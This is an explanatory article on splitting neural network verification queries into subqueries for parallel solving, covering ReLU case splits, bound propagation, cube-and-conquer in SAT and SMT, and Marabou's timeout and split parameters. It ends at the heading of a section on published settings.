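# Splitting a neural network verification query into parts for parallel solving

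## Verification queries, ReLU phases and what a split does

Neural network verification means proving how a trained network behaves. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of outputs that must never occur. It either finds an input in the region that produces such an output or proves that none exists. Testing can find such an input but cannot rule one out, because even a small region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points.

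Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early verifier built for neural networks, needed 180,288 seconds (just over two days) to prove one property of one network with 300 neurons. Splitting the query into parts and giving each part to its own processor can shorten the wait. The speed-up depends on where the query is split. Combining the answers correctly requires a simple rule, which is easier to state after defining some terms.

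### Networks and queries

In a feed-forward network, values pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, b. Here the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(b) = max(0, b). A ReLU has two phases. In the active phase, b is positive and the neuron outputs it unchanged; in the inactive phase, b is negative and the neuron outputs zero. Papers differ on which phase includes b = 0, but the output is zero either way.

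A query is a network together with constraints on its inputs and outputs. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) describe the parallel mode of Marabou, an open-source verifier. They write every query as a conjunction of linear constraints and ReLU constraints. A linear constraint sets a weighted sum of variables equal to a constant or bounds it above or below by one. A ReLU constraint has the form ReLU(b) = f, where b is the neuron's value before activation and f its value after. The weighted sums inside the network, the input region and the condition on the output are all linear, so only the ReLU constraints are nonlinear. The query is SAT (satisfiable) if some assignment of values meets every constraint, and UNSAT if none does.

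The output constraint in a verification query describes a violation of the property being checked. To prove that an output y always stays below 4.5, the user asks for an input with y ≥ 4.5, and an UNSAT result proves the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same convention for the field's annual competition, where a tool proves a property by showing that the specification of its counterexample is unsatisfiable. When a violation can take several forms, such as a digit classifier mistaking a digit for any of the nine others, each form can become a separate query.

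A toy query will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its input box is one that Wu and colleagues use for illustration:

- Input bounds: −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2.
- Weighted sums: b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2.
- ReLU constraints: f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2).
- Output: y = f1 + f2, with the violation y ≥ 4.5.

The value of y cannot reach 4.5, so the query is UNSAT. The sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of the four numbers 0, b1, b2 and b1 + b2. Neither b1 nor b2 exceeds 3, and b1 + b2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. The maximum of y is therefore 3, reached at x1 = 1 with x2 = 2 or x2 = −2. This argument relies on the simple weights of this toy example, and a verifier needs a method that works for any weights.

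### What bounds can settle, and where they fail

Bound propagation takes the least computation of these methods. The verifier starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The simplest form, interval propagation, computes the upper bound of a weighted sum using the upper bound of each variable with a positive weight and the lower bound of each variable with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower bound. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

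In the running example, b1 lies between −2 − 2 = −4 and 1 + 2 = 3, and b2 = x1 − x2 lies between −2 − 2 = −4 and 1 − (−2) = 3. After the ReLUs, each neuron contributes a value in [0, 3], so y lies in [0, 6]. If the forbidden value were 6.5, these bounds would be enough to show that the query is UNSAT. Interval propagation cannot decide the query for the actual value of 4.5, because 4.5 lies inside [0, 6] and there may be no input for which y reaches the upper bound of 6.

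The bound is double the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and adds their peaks, even though b1 reaches 3 only when x2 = 2 and b2 reaches 3 only when x2 = −2. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem. In their example, naive interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22 for a steering angle whose true maximum is 16. Their method carries formulas in the input variables through the network instead of numbers. This gives the correct 16, but only because both hidden neurons in that example are certain to be positive. Where a neuron's sign is uncertain, the method falls back to numeric bounds, so on the running example it would return 6 again.

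A sharper method than plain intervals can prove this query UNSAT without any search. On the range [−4, 3], the ReLU lies on or below the line from (−4, 0) to (3, 3), so each neuron's output is at most 3(b + 4)/7. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 3(2·x1 + 8)/7, whose largest value is 30/7, or about 4.29, which is below 4.5. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), Marabou runs this type of analysis by default. With a threshold of 4 instead of 4.5, the analysis would also be inconclusive. The running example uses plain intervals because a reader can redo the arithmetic by hand.

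Bounds can also show that a ReLU is fixed, meaning it has only one possible phase, and this use matters more for splitting. If a neuron's lower bound is zero or more, the neuron can only be active, so f = b. If its upper bound is zero or less, it can only be inactive, so f = 0. In either case, the verifier can replace the ReLU constraint with a linear one. In the running example, neither ReLU is fixed, because [−4, 3] straddles zero. If x1 instead ranged over [2, 3], both sums would lie in [0, 5], both ReLUs would be fixed active, and y would equal 2·x1 exactly.

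### Searching case by case

A query whose ReLUs are all fixed is a linear program, a conjunction of linear constraints, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Unfixed ReLUs make a query harder to solve. A solver handles an unfixed ReLU with a case split. It makes two copies of the query, adds b ≥ 0 and f = b to one and b ≤ 0 and f = 0 to the other, and considers each in turn.

*Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial on the tool, describes the resulting loop. The solver sets the ReLU constraints aside and looks for an assignment that satisfies the linear ones. If there is none, the current case is UNSAT. If there is one, the solver checks it against the ReLU constraints. If the assignment satisfies those too, it is a counterexample and the answer is SAT. Otherwise the solver splits the case in two and repeats the process on each half. The cases form a tree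 with the original query at the root. Most current verifiers interleave this search with bound propagation, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). At each node the solver recomputes the bounds under the phases chosen so far and discards the subtree below if those bounds rule out a violation.

A solver of this kind is complete, meaning it always ends in SAT or UNSAT given enough time. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, as the toy query showed.

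Checking every combination of phases can take too long. Each unfixed ReLU has two possible phases, so k of them allow up to 2^k combinations, each requiring a linear program. Two neurons give up to four linear programs, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. The actual number can be smaller because phases can depend on each other. For example, if two neurons compute x and x − 1 from a single input x, the second cannot be active while the first is inactive, so only three of the four combinations occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the number of regions on which a network is linear. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, this number grows no faster than n^(h·d). Six hidden layers of 50 neurons over five inputs give 50^30, or roughly 10^51 ignoring constant factors, which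 is far below 10^90 but still too many to enumerate. Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm does essentially better than such enumeration in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard Boolean satisfiability is.

Solvers in practice visit a tiny part of the tree. Reluplex first tries to repair a violated ReLU by adjusting its input or output value, and in the 2017 experiments it split on a ReLU only after five such attempts. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the tightened bounds to fix all the rest. Splitting is worthwhile because one well-chosen split can fix many other ReLUs. The same experiments show how much slower a solver can be when it handles splits badly. On eight simple satisfiable queries, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran into the four-hour limit on the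 other five. According to its logs, it timed out on exactly those queries that needed case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Marabou has since replaced Reluplex with a newer procedure at each node of the search, but it still splits queries into cases.

The verification problem is NP-complete, so no method removes the worst case entirely. Katz and colleagues gave the first proof, by encoding Boolean formulas as networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in it and repaired them. One gap was that the proof used the violating input as the witness for a SAT answer without showing that this input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the choice of phases as the witness instead, which leaves only a linear program to check. The same reasoning shows that queries with a bounded number of ReLUs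 can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from choosing the phases. The problem remains hard even with a single hidden layer, and Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random changes to the weights do not remove the hardness either.

This limits what parallel hardware can do by brute force. A thousand workers can cover about ten levels of splits in a full binary tree, since 2^10 is 1,024, but a full tree over 300 unfixed ReLUs has 300 levels. Splitting a query helps when it makes the parts easier to solve.

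### When the parts answer for the whole

A subquery is the original query plus the constraints that a split adds. A set of subqueries is an exhaustive partition if together they cover every input that the original covered, that is, if the original is equivalent to "subquery 1 or subquery 2 or … or subquery k". With an exhaustive partition, the original query is SAT when any subquery is SAT, and UNSAT only when all subqueries are UNSAT.

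If any subquery is SAT, the original query is SAT, because a subquery contains all the original constraints and any input that satisfies it also satisfies the original. This holds even if the split is not exhaustive. If the split is exhaustive and every subquery is UNSAT, the original is UNSAT, because any violating input would satisfy at least one subquery.

The parts of a split must together cover the whole original query, or UNSAT answers on all of them don't prove it UNSAT. If an input range [0, 1] is split into [0, 0.4] and [0.5, 1], for example, UNSAT answers on both parts don't rule out a solution between 0.4 and 0.5. Overlap is harmless, and the split in Reluplex has some: it sets the lower bound of b to zero on one side and the upper bound to zero on the other, so both halves contain b = 0. Katz and colleagues prove the method sound by following an arbitrary solution down the tree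 and observing that at every split at least one of the two children still contains it. In the 2020 paper, Wu and colleagues make one of the two inequalities strict, which avoids the overlap without losing any solutions.

A timeout is neither SAT nor UNSAT. If 99 of 100 subqueries return UNSAT and the last one times out, the original query is still unresolved, and the solver has to finish that subquery or split it further, as Marabou does automatically. All other workers can stop as soon as one subquery returns SAT, but the solver can report UNSAT only after every subquery, including the slowest, has returned UNSAT.

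The rule does not depend on how the subqueries are produced. Input splitting divides the range of an input variable, while phase splitting fixes a ReLU to active in one subquery and inactive in the other. Both give exhaustive partitions. Wu and colleagues state that their parallel algorithm is sound and complete if the underlying solver is sound and complete and the partition is exhaustive. Because each subquery is itself a full verification query, separate machines can solve the parts without communicating, and each machine can split its part further under the same rule.

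### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence about splitting comes from one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype of the system replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks totaling under 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

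Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, and the first four became the standard test. Properties 1 and 2 cover a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500, and property 2 requires that it never be the highest of the five scores. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" as the advisory when the intruder is directly ahead and either approaching or moving away more slowly than the aircraft. Wu and colleagues ran all four on all 45 networks, which makes 180 queries. The 2026 competition still used those 180, plus six more, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Input splitting works unusually well on these networks because they have only five inputs, so the results may not hold for image networks with hundreds or thousands.

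## Cube-and-conquer, the SAT-solving method behind the idea

Marabou's split-and-conquer mode is modeled on cube-and-conquer, a method for Boolean satisfiability, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables), at least one of which must be true. "SAT" is short for both the problem and the answer "satisfiable".

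*Cube and Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and colleagues, 2011) combines two existing kinds of solver. A conflict-driven solver guesses a value for one variable and then applies unit propagation, which means that when only one literal in a clause can still be true, the solver makes it true. This may force further literals. If every literal in a clause is false, the solver identifies the guesses that caused the conflict and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It guesses quickly, preferring variables from recent conflicts, and does best when a short refutation exists. A lookahead solver spends much longer on each guess to find the variable whose value most affects the whole formula.

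In cube-and-conquer, the lookahead solver makes the first guesses and splits the problem into thousands or millions of parts. The conflict-driven solver then solves each part. The combination beat either solver alone on several hard competition problems. The parts are independent, so they are also easy to solve in parallel.

### Choosing where to cut

To test a variable, the lookahead solver sets it to true, propagates, records how much the formula changed, and undoes the step. It then does the same with false. The simplest measure of change is the number of variables that propagation assigned. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, prefer to count and weigh the shortened clauses, because short clauses make later propagation more likely. They multiply the score for true by the score for false, so a variable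 that simplifies both halves ranks above one that nearly solves one half and leaves the other unchanged.

A formula with five variables and eight clauses shows the procedure. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

- First group: (¬p ∨ q ∨ r), (¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬r), (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r), (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r)
- Second group: (p ∨ s ∨ t), (p ∨ s ∨ ¬t), (p ∨ ¬s ∨ t), (p ∨ ¬s ∨ ¬t)

Setting p to true satisfies the second group and shortens all four clauses of the first group to two literals. Setting p to false does the reverse. If the score multiplies the numbers of new two-literal clauses from the two settings, p scores 4 × 4 = 16. Setting any other variable either way shortens two clauses, so each of those variables scores 2 × 2 = 4. The solver therefore splits on p. Splitting on q would leave the second group intact in both halves, so two workers would each have to refute it.

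The split on p produces two cubes, p and ¬p. A cube is a conjunction of literals, and adding it to the formula gives one subproblem. On the cube p, the conflict-driven solver might first try setting q to true. The third clause then forces r to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. From this conflict the solver learns the clause (¬p ∨ ¬q), which makes q false. The first two clauses then require r to be both true and false, so the cube is UNSAT. The cube ¬p is UNSAT for the same reason, with s and t in place of q and r. Every assignment makes p either true or false, so the two cubes form an exhaustive partition and the formula is UNSAT.

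Another round of cutting would give four cubes: p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ s and ¬p ∧ ¬s, where ∧ means "and". The second variable differs between the branches because the solver repeats the lookahead at every node of the tree. The extra round would be wasted on this formula, since the conflict-driven solver needs only one guess to finish each of the two earlier cubes, p and ¬p.

### Deciding when to stop

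The solver needs a cutoff, a rule for when to stop cutting a branch and hand it over. van der Tak, Heule and Biere (2012), in *Concurrent Cube-and-Conquer*, set out the standard rule. For each branch the lookahead solver computes

d = D² × (D + I) / n,

where D is the number of variables it has guessed, I the number that propagation has forced, and n the total number of free variables. A high d suggests that the conflict-driven solver will finish the branch quickly. With 20 guesses and 40% of the variables assigned, for instance, d is 400 × 0.4 = 160.

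The solver cuts the branch off once d exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1,000 and rises by 5% with every guess. The threshold falls by 30% when the lookahead solver refutes a branch by itself, on the assumption that the conflict-driven solver would have been faster. It also falls by 30% when a branch has so many guesses that the number of cubes could become unmanageable.

The cutoff has to predict how long a different solver, which has not started yet, will take, but d measures progress in the lookahead solver. According to van der Tak and colleagues, thousands or millions of cubes often finish almost instantly while one or two take most of the total time. The lookahead solver should have stopped earlier on the easy branches and gone deeper on the hard ones. On some problems no cutoff helps. A guess that barely simplifies the formula leaves two problems about as hard as the original, as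 the split on q would have done above. With 900 seconds for each application problem from the 2009 SAT competition, cube-and-conquer solved 114 and a plain conflict-driven solver solved 171.

Concurrent cube-and-conquer runs the lookahead solver and a conflict-driven solver at the same time instead of relying on the prediction. Whenever the lookahead solver makes a guess, it sends that guess to the conflict-driven solver, which immediately starts on the new branch. If the conflict-driven solver refutes the branch before the next guess arrives, both solvers backtrack without splitting that branch further. Sometimes the refutation covers a shorter cube higher in the tree, and the lookahead solver then abandons everything below that point.

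In this pure form, the method uses two processors on a single branch and produces no cubes for other workers. van der Tak and colleagues therefore restored a cutoff, with a threshold that changes depending on which solver finishes first. If the conflict-driven solver finishes a branch first, the threshold moves towards 0.4 times that branch's d, so that similar branches go to the parallel workers sooner. If the lookahead solver finishes first, the threshold moves towards 3 times d, so that cutoffs happen deeper.

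Cutting helped on a minority of formulas, and the race also made it possible to identify most of them within a few seconds. The solver stops cutting if the lookahead solver has finished first on ten or fewer cubes after five seconds. It also stops if it reaches a branch where it has taken the more strongly simplified half more than 20 times without a refutation. This test accepted 85 of 592 application problems from the 2009 and 2011 competitions and 169 of 557 crafted ones. On the accepted crafted problems, with an hour for each, the concurrent solver solved 112 and the plain conflict-driven solver solved 90. On the rejected crafted problems, with 900 seconds for each, the concurrent solver solved 115 and the plain solver solved 141.

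### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

The method's best-known success is a 2016 proof by Heule and colleagues that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two sets so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to this question. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

The encoding has one variable per number, and the variable is true if the number is in the first set. Each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three numbers to be in the first set, and the other requires at least one to be in the second. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

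The lookahead solver first cut this formula into exactly one million cubes, which took about 1,000 seconds on one core. It stopped on each branch when the formula there contained about 3,000 two-literal clauses, which produced cubes of 12 to 49 literals. A balanced tree 20 levels deep would have given about the same number of cubes, but balanced trees perform badly on hard combinatorial problems. A second round cut each cube again, for billions of sub-cubes in total. For each cube, one conflict-driven solver worked through all the sub-cubes in sequence and kept the clauses it had learned.

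Splitting the problem into cubes took 21,900 CPU hours and solving them took 13,200, about four CPU years in total. On 800 cores, this took about two days. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate containing the cubes. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000. A separate step in the proof shows that the cubes cover every assignment.

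The choice of splits greatly affected the computing time. Heule and colleagues estimated 300,000 CPU hours with the solver's default scoring, and tuning the constants by hand reduced this to 35,000. They also compared several scoring rules on five random cubes from the first round. The tuned rule was faster than a plain conflict-driven solver on all five. The simplest rule, counting assigned variables, was slower than not splitting at all on four of the five. Later work has not always needed such tuning. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) applied cube-and-conquer to another combinatorial conjecture using general-purpose splitting tools, though it notes that some earlier problems required splits designed by hand.

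The satisfiable case shows how uneven a partition can be in another respect. Of the million subproblems for 7,824, only one was SAT.

### Splitting when the formula contains arithmetic

A neural network query mixes logical choices with real numbers, so it is closer to satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) than to plain SAT. An SMT formula may contain statements such as x + y ≤ 3, called atoms, in place of plain Boolean variables. A SAT solver chooses which atoms are true, and a theory solver checks whether those choices are consistent.

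SMT solvers partition a formula in two main ways. One is to pick k atoms and make a cube for each of the 2^k combinations of true and false. The other, scattering, builds the parts one at a time. The first part is the formula plus a cube C1, the second is the formula plus "not C1, and C2", and so on, until the last part covers the cases outside all the earlier cubes. Scattering can produce any number of parts, and the solver can keep searching before it makes each new part to find better atoms.

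Splitting a problem with lookahead can make it faster or slower to solve. In *Lookahead in Partitioning SMT*, Hyvärinen, Marescotti and Sharygina (2021) used lookahead to split problems in two, choosing ones that their solver could finish in 100 to 1,000 seconds without splitting. Their timings exclude the splitting itself. Of 13 problems about equality and uninterpreted functions, ten became faster when split in two, and the other three did when split into 64 parts. For linear arithmetic over the real numbers, lookahead helped on 60% of 144 problems, but some took up to six times as long as without a split. On one of these, the running time kept growing as the number of parts rose to 2,048, even with a solver for every part.

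The likely cause is the simplex algorithm, which SMT solvers use to check linear inequalities. It keeps values that satisfy every inequality chosen so far. If the solver adds an inequality that these values violate, simplex must repair them, which can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. Solvers therefore normally make guesses that agree with the current values. Lookahead scores only the Boolean part of the formula, so it can force the solver into inequalities that need long repairs. This matters for neural networks because every part of a ReLU query also contains linear inequalities.

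*Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving* (Wilson, Noetzli and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to choose atoms that need less computation, using 214 hard problems. Lookahead again did poorly, partly because it often ran out of time before it finished splitting the problem. Choosing the atoms most active in recent conflicts was worse than choosing at random. Choosing the earliest guesses on the solver's current search path worked well, perhaps because they depend less on each other.

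The comparison also included a portfolio, in which every core works on the whole problem with a different random seed and the first answer ends the run. The portfolio did better than partitioning on fewer than 32 cores and worse on larger numbers. Splitting the cores evenly between the two methods beat a pure portfolio even on small numbers of cores. On 256 cores, the best mixture reduced the PAR-2 score by 34% compared with a single solver. PAR-2 adds up the running times and counts each unsolved problem as twice the time limit.

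*Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner, 2026) describes a system, built into the solver Z3, that splits the formula during the search. All workers start on the whole formula with a budget of 1,000 conflicts. When a worker exhausts its budget, it reports back, and the system may then split that branch on the atom most active in the worker's recent conflicts. The worker's next budget is 1.5 times as large. When a worker refutes a cube, it also reports which literals the refutation used. If it refuted p ∧ q ∧ r using only p, the system closes every branch under p.

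With eight solving threads and 20 minutes per problem, this raised the number solved from 2 to 8 of 44 problems in linear integer arithmetic, and from 1 to 4 of 38 in linear real arithmetic. Shapiro and colleagues chose conflict activity over lookahead after experiments, whereas Wilson and colleagues had found activity worse than choosing at random. Timing may explain the disagreement, since Wilson and colleagues started splitting after three seconds, while the Z3 system picks one atom at a time, after a worker has spent effort on that branch without solving it.

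### Learning where to split

*Learning Splitting Heuristics in Divide-and-Conquer SAT Solvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai and Ge, 2025) replaces hand-tuned scoring rules with a neural network trained to choose the split variable. The solver, RDC-SAT, represents the current formula as a graph of variables and clauses, including the clauses learned so far, and the network ranks the variables. During training, the reward for a split was the negative of the time to an answer. For an UNSAT formula, this is the time to choose the split plus the time to solve the slower half. For a SAT formula, it is the time to choose the split plus the time to solve the satisfiable half, or the faster half if both are satisfiable.

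The training formulas were small and random, with 300 or 350 variables. Zhai and Ge then tested RDC-SAT with 16 threads and a limit of 5,000 seconds. They left out problems that none of the compared methods solved.

| Test set | Splitting rule | Solved | Average PAR-2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger random formulas (141) | RDC-SAT | 129 | 1,490 |
| Larger random formulas (141) | Best conventional rule | 124 | 1,989 |
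| SAT Competition 2023 (140) | RDC-SAT | 135 | 943 |
| SAT Competition 2023 (140) | Best conventional rule | 133 | 1,108 |

The PAR-2 score fell by 25% on the random formulas and by 15% on the competition problems, which were unlike anything in the training set. Neural networks have struggled to speed up a solver's ordinary guesses because the solver makes them too often. Splits are rare, about 60 per random formula, and choosing them took 0.12% of the solving time on those formulas. The gains are relative to other splitting rules in the same solver, and Zhai and Ge do not claim to beat the best parallel SAT solvers, most of which use portfolios.

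Language models have not outperformed hand-written rules at choosing which variables to split on. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to choose split variables in formulas with at most 600 variables. On the first attempt, the model solved 46 of 100 problems and the best hand-written rule solved 52. Over five attempts, both solved 53.

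### From literals to ReLU phases

The structure of cube-and-conquer carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. A ReLU phase corresponds to a literal, and a choice of phases for several ReLUs corresponds to a cube. Bound propagation serves the same purpose as unit propagation, since fixing one phase can fix others. Iterative propagation, a preprocessing step for ReLUs, partly derives from lookahead. Unlike the 2011 method, Marabou also splits during solving, whenever a subquery times out.

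A verification query can also be split by dividing the range of a network input. Because the range is continuous, the solver can divide it at any point and then divide the parts again, whereas a Boolean variable has only two values and can't be split further once a cube has fixed it. Wu and colleagues built both kinds of split into Marabou 2.0, which by default divides input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs.

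A cube helps a SAT solver by removing and shortening clauses, whereas splitting a network query helps mainly by tightening numeric bounds, and can settle the query without fixing the phase of a single ReLU. In the running example, interval propagation put y in [0, 6], which does not rule out y ≥ 4.5. Splitting the range of x2 at zero gives two subqueries. When x2 lies in [0, 2], b1 lies in [−2, 3] and b2 in [−4, 1], so y is at most 3 + 1 = 4. The other half gives the same limit with b1 and b2 exchanged. Both subqueries are therefore UNSAT, although both ReLUs remain unfixed in each. A score that counted fixed ReLUs, the closest equivalent of counting assigned variables, would rate this split at zero.

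## Setting the timeouts and the number of parts

Marabou's split-and-conquer mode runs the solver on each subquery for a limited time and splits the subquery again only if that time runs out, so it does not have to predict how hard a subquery will be. Wu and colleagues control the process with four numbers: the initial number of parts (N0), the initial timeout (T0), the number of parts made from each subquery that times out (N), and the factor by which the timeout then grows (F).

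### The algorithm and a worked trace

1. Cut the query into N0 subqueries and place each in a queue with the timeout T0.
2. Take the next subquery from the queue, together with its timeout t, and run the solver on it for at most t seconds.
3. If the answer is SAT, stop all workers and report SAT.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, drop the subquery.
5. If the solver times out, cut the subquery into N parts and add them to the queue with the timeout t × F.
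6. Return to step 2. Report UNSAT once the queue is empty and no worker is still running.

The solver calls do not depend on each other, so many workers can take subqueries from the same queue. With more than one worker, an empty queue is not enough to conclude UNSAT, because a subquery that is still running may time out and add new parts to the queue.

The following trace uses invented running times, with N0 = N = 4, T0 = 5 s, F = 1.5 and four workers. It ignores the time needed to make the cuts. Every call that finishes returns UNSAT.

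| Round | Timeout | The four calls | Wall-clock time | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 1 s, 2 s, 3 s, timeout | 5 s | 11 s |
| 2 | 7.5 s | 2 s, 3 s, 4 s, timeout | 7.5 s | 16.5 s |
| 3 | 11.25 s | 3 s, 3 s, 3 s, 3 s | 3 s | 12 s |
| Total | | | 15.5 s | 39.5 s |

The two calls that time out use 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 s of CPU time. The four workers also work for only 39.5 s of the 62 s available to them over 15.5 s, because the queue stays empty until the hard subquery times out. A user who knew the ten final parts in advance could have the same four workers solve them in 7 s.

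### Static and dynamic splitting

If T0 is infinite, no call can time out. All the cuts happen before solving starts, N and F have no effect, and the algorithm becomes static splitting into N0 parts. In the trace, a static run would take as long as solving the fourth original part, so dynamic splitting is faster there only if that part would take more than 15.5 s without further cuts.

Static splitting wastes no solver calls. It also lists all the subqueries before solving begins. A user can therefore check that they cover the original query, submit them to an ordinary batch system, and later repeat the run on the same parts. Dynamic splitting can produce different parts on each run, because a subquery that finishes in 4.9 s on a lightly loaded machine may exceed a 5 s timeout on a busy one. Measuring effort in conflicts instead of seconds, as Z3 does, makes the splits depend less on the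 machine.

Static splitting suffers from the cutoff problem known from SAT solving, where a single wrong prediction can keep one worker busy for hours while the others sit idle. Dynamic splitting relies on measurement instead, making extra cuts only where a subquery has proved hard. Z3's *PARALLEL PROJECT NOTES*, which its developers keep alongside the code, describe an ideal solver with no static cuts, in which the set of cubes grows on demand and every thread has work.

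A solver that splits during the search can still split too soon. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou with Neurify, a verifier that divides the input region rapidly without waiting for a long solver call to time out. Neurify solved some queries quickly but solved few more after the first 1,500 seconds of a one-hour limit. They suggest that Neurify's regions multiplied exponentially, whereas splitting only after a timeout slowed Marabou on some queries but let it solve more overall. The two tools also compute bounds differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of early splitting.

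### Making sure the process ends

The four parameters cannot make an answer wrong, because soundness depends only on the solver and the partitions. The algorithm could still run forever if subqueries kept timing out and being split into parts that also timed out. Wu and colleagues note that the algorithm terminates when F is greater than 1, under modest assumptions about the solver and the cuts.

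After d cuts the timeout is T0 × F^d, which eventually exceeds any fixed number. If no part of the query takes the solver more than M seconds, every chain of timeouts ends by the time T0 × F^d reaches M. With T0 = 5 s, F = 1.5 and M equal to one hour, a chain can contain at most 17 cuts. In the worst case, where the cuts never make the query easier, the calls that time out would take 2 hours and 44 minutes in total before the last call succeeded, much longer than running the solver once for an hour.

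With F = 1, the timeout never grows, so termination depends entirely on the cuts. *Cubing for Tuning* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2025) shows that a similar procedure with a fixed budget terminates if every chain of cuts reaches, after a finite number of steps, a part that the solver can finish within the budget. This condition fails, however small the parts are, if the timeout is shorter than the time needed to load the network and propagate bounds once.

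Limiting the depth of splitting also guarantees that a run ends, though sometimes without an answer. Certora's prover for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) splits a problem recursively down to a maximum depth, and reports a timeout if it cannot solve a part at that depth. An overall time limit on a Marabou run likewise guarantees an end but not an answer.

A growing budget can also overflow the variable that stores it. In Z3 version 4.16.0, released in February 2026, some easy problems in mixed integer and real arithmetic ran forever in the parallel mode, although earlier versions had solved them in under a second. In *Fix unsigned overflow in parallel solver conflict budget escalation* (pull request 10076 in Z3's repository), Bjorner attributes this to storing the workers' conflict budget in an unsigned integer with a maximum of about 4.29 billion. After 37 increases from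 1,000 by a factor of 1.5, the budget was 3.27 billion, and the next increase should have raised it to 4.91 billion. Instead, it wrapped around to 618 million, then kept climbing and wrapping around. A cube that needed more conflicts than the highest value the budget reached could never finish.

The correction, listed in Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* under version 5.0.0, keeps the budget at its maximum once it gets there. In one of Z3's two parallel solvers, the same change also made the first budget unlimited by default, which is equivalent to an infinite T0.

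The overflow is probably not the whole explanation. A worker that used up every budget before the overflow would go through nearly ten billion conflicts, far more than a problem that once took less than a second should need. More likely, the workers were raising the budget after failures that had nothing to do with conflicts. A developer corrected a fault of this kind in Z3 in June 2026, according to its commit log. When a cube contained arithmetic that the solver could not decide, the worker raised the budget and tried the same cube again, without end. The corrected worker raises the budget only if it ran out of conflicts, and otherwise gives up and reports "unknown". A script that runs a verifier needs a similar check, because neither more time nor more cuts will help with a subquery that failed on an unsupported type of layer.

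### How much work the timeouts waste

Wu and colleagues treat calls that time out as wasted, and they prove a bound on how many there can be when the query is UNSAT. The algorithm starts with N0 calls, and each timeout adds another N. A run with t timeouts thus makes N0 + N·t calls in total, and the fraction that time out is

t / (N0 + N·t) < 1/N.

The inequality holds because N0 is greater than zero. The trace has 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 calls, and 2 of them time out. This fraction, one sixth, is below the bound of one quarter.

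Wu and colleagues also count the original query as a call that timed out, which would make 3 timeouts in 13 calls in the trace. With that extra call, the bound holds only if N is no larger than N0, a condition that the direct count does not need.

The bound applies to the number of calls, not the time they take. In the trace, the calls that timed out were a sixth of the total but took 32% of the CPU time (12.5 of 39.5 s), because a call that times out always runs for its full timeout, while a successful call can be much shorter. If each of the ten successful calls had taken 0.1 s, the share would have been 93%. A larger N lowers the bound, but perhaps only by adding quick calls to the total, which saves no time.

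The time lost to failed calls along one chain of timeouts depends on F. The calls in the chain have timeouts of T0, T0·F, T0·F² and so on. If the call that succeeds has timeout T, the failed calls before it take (T − T0)/(F − 1) in total. With F = 1.5, this is always less than 2T. In the trace, T is 11.25 s and the total is 2 × (11.25 − 5) = 12.5 s. With F = 2 the total is less than T, but with F = 1.1 it can approach 10T.

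### Published settings

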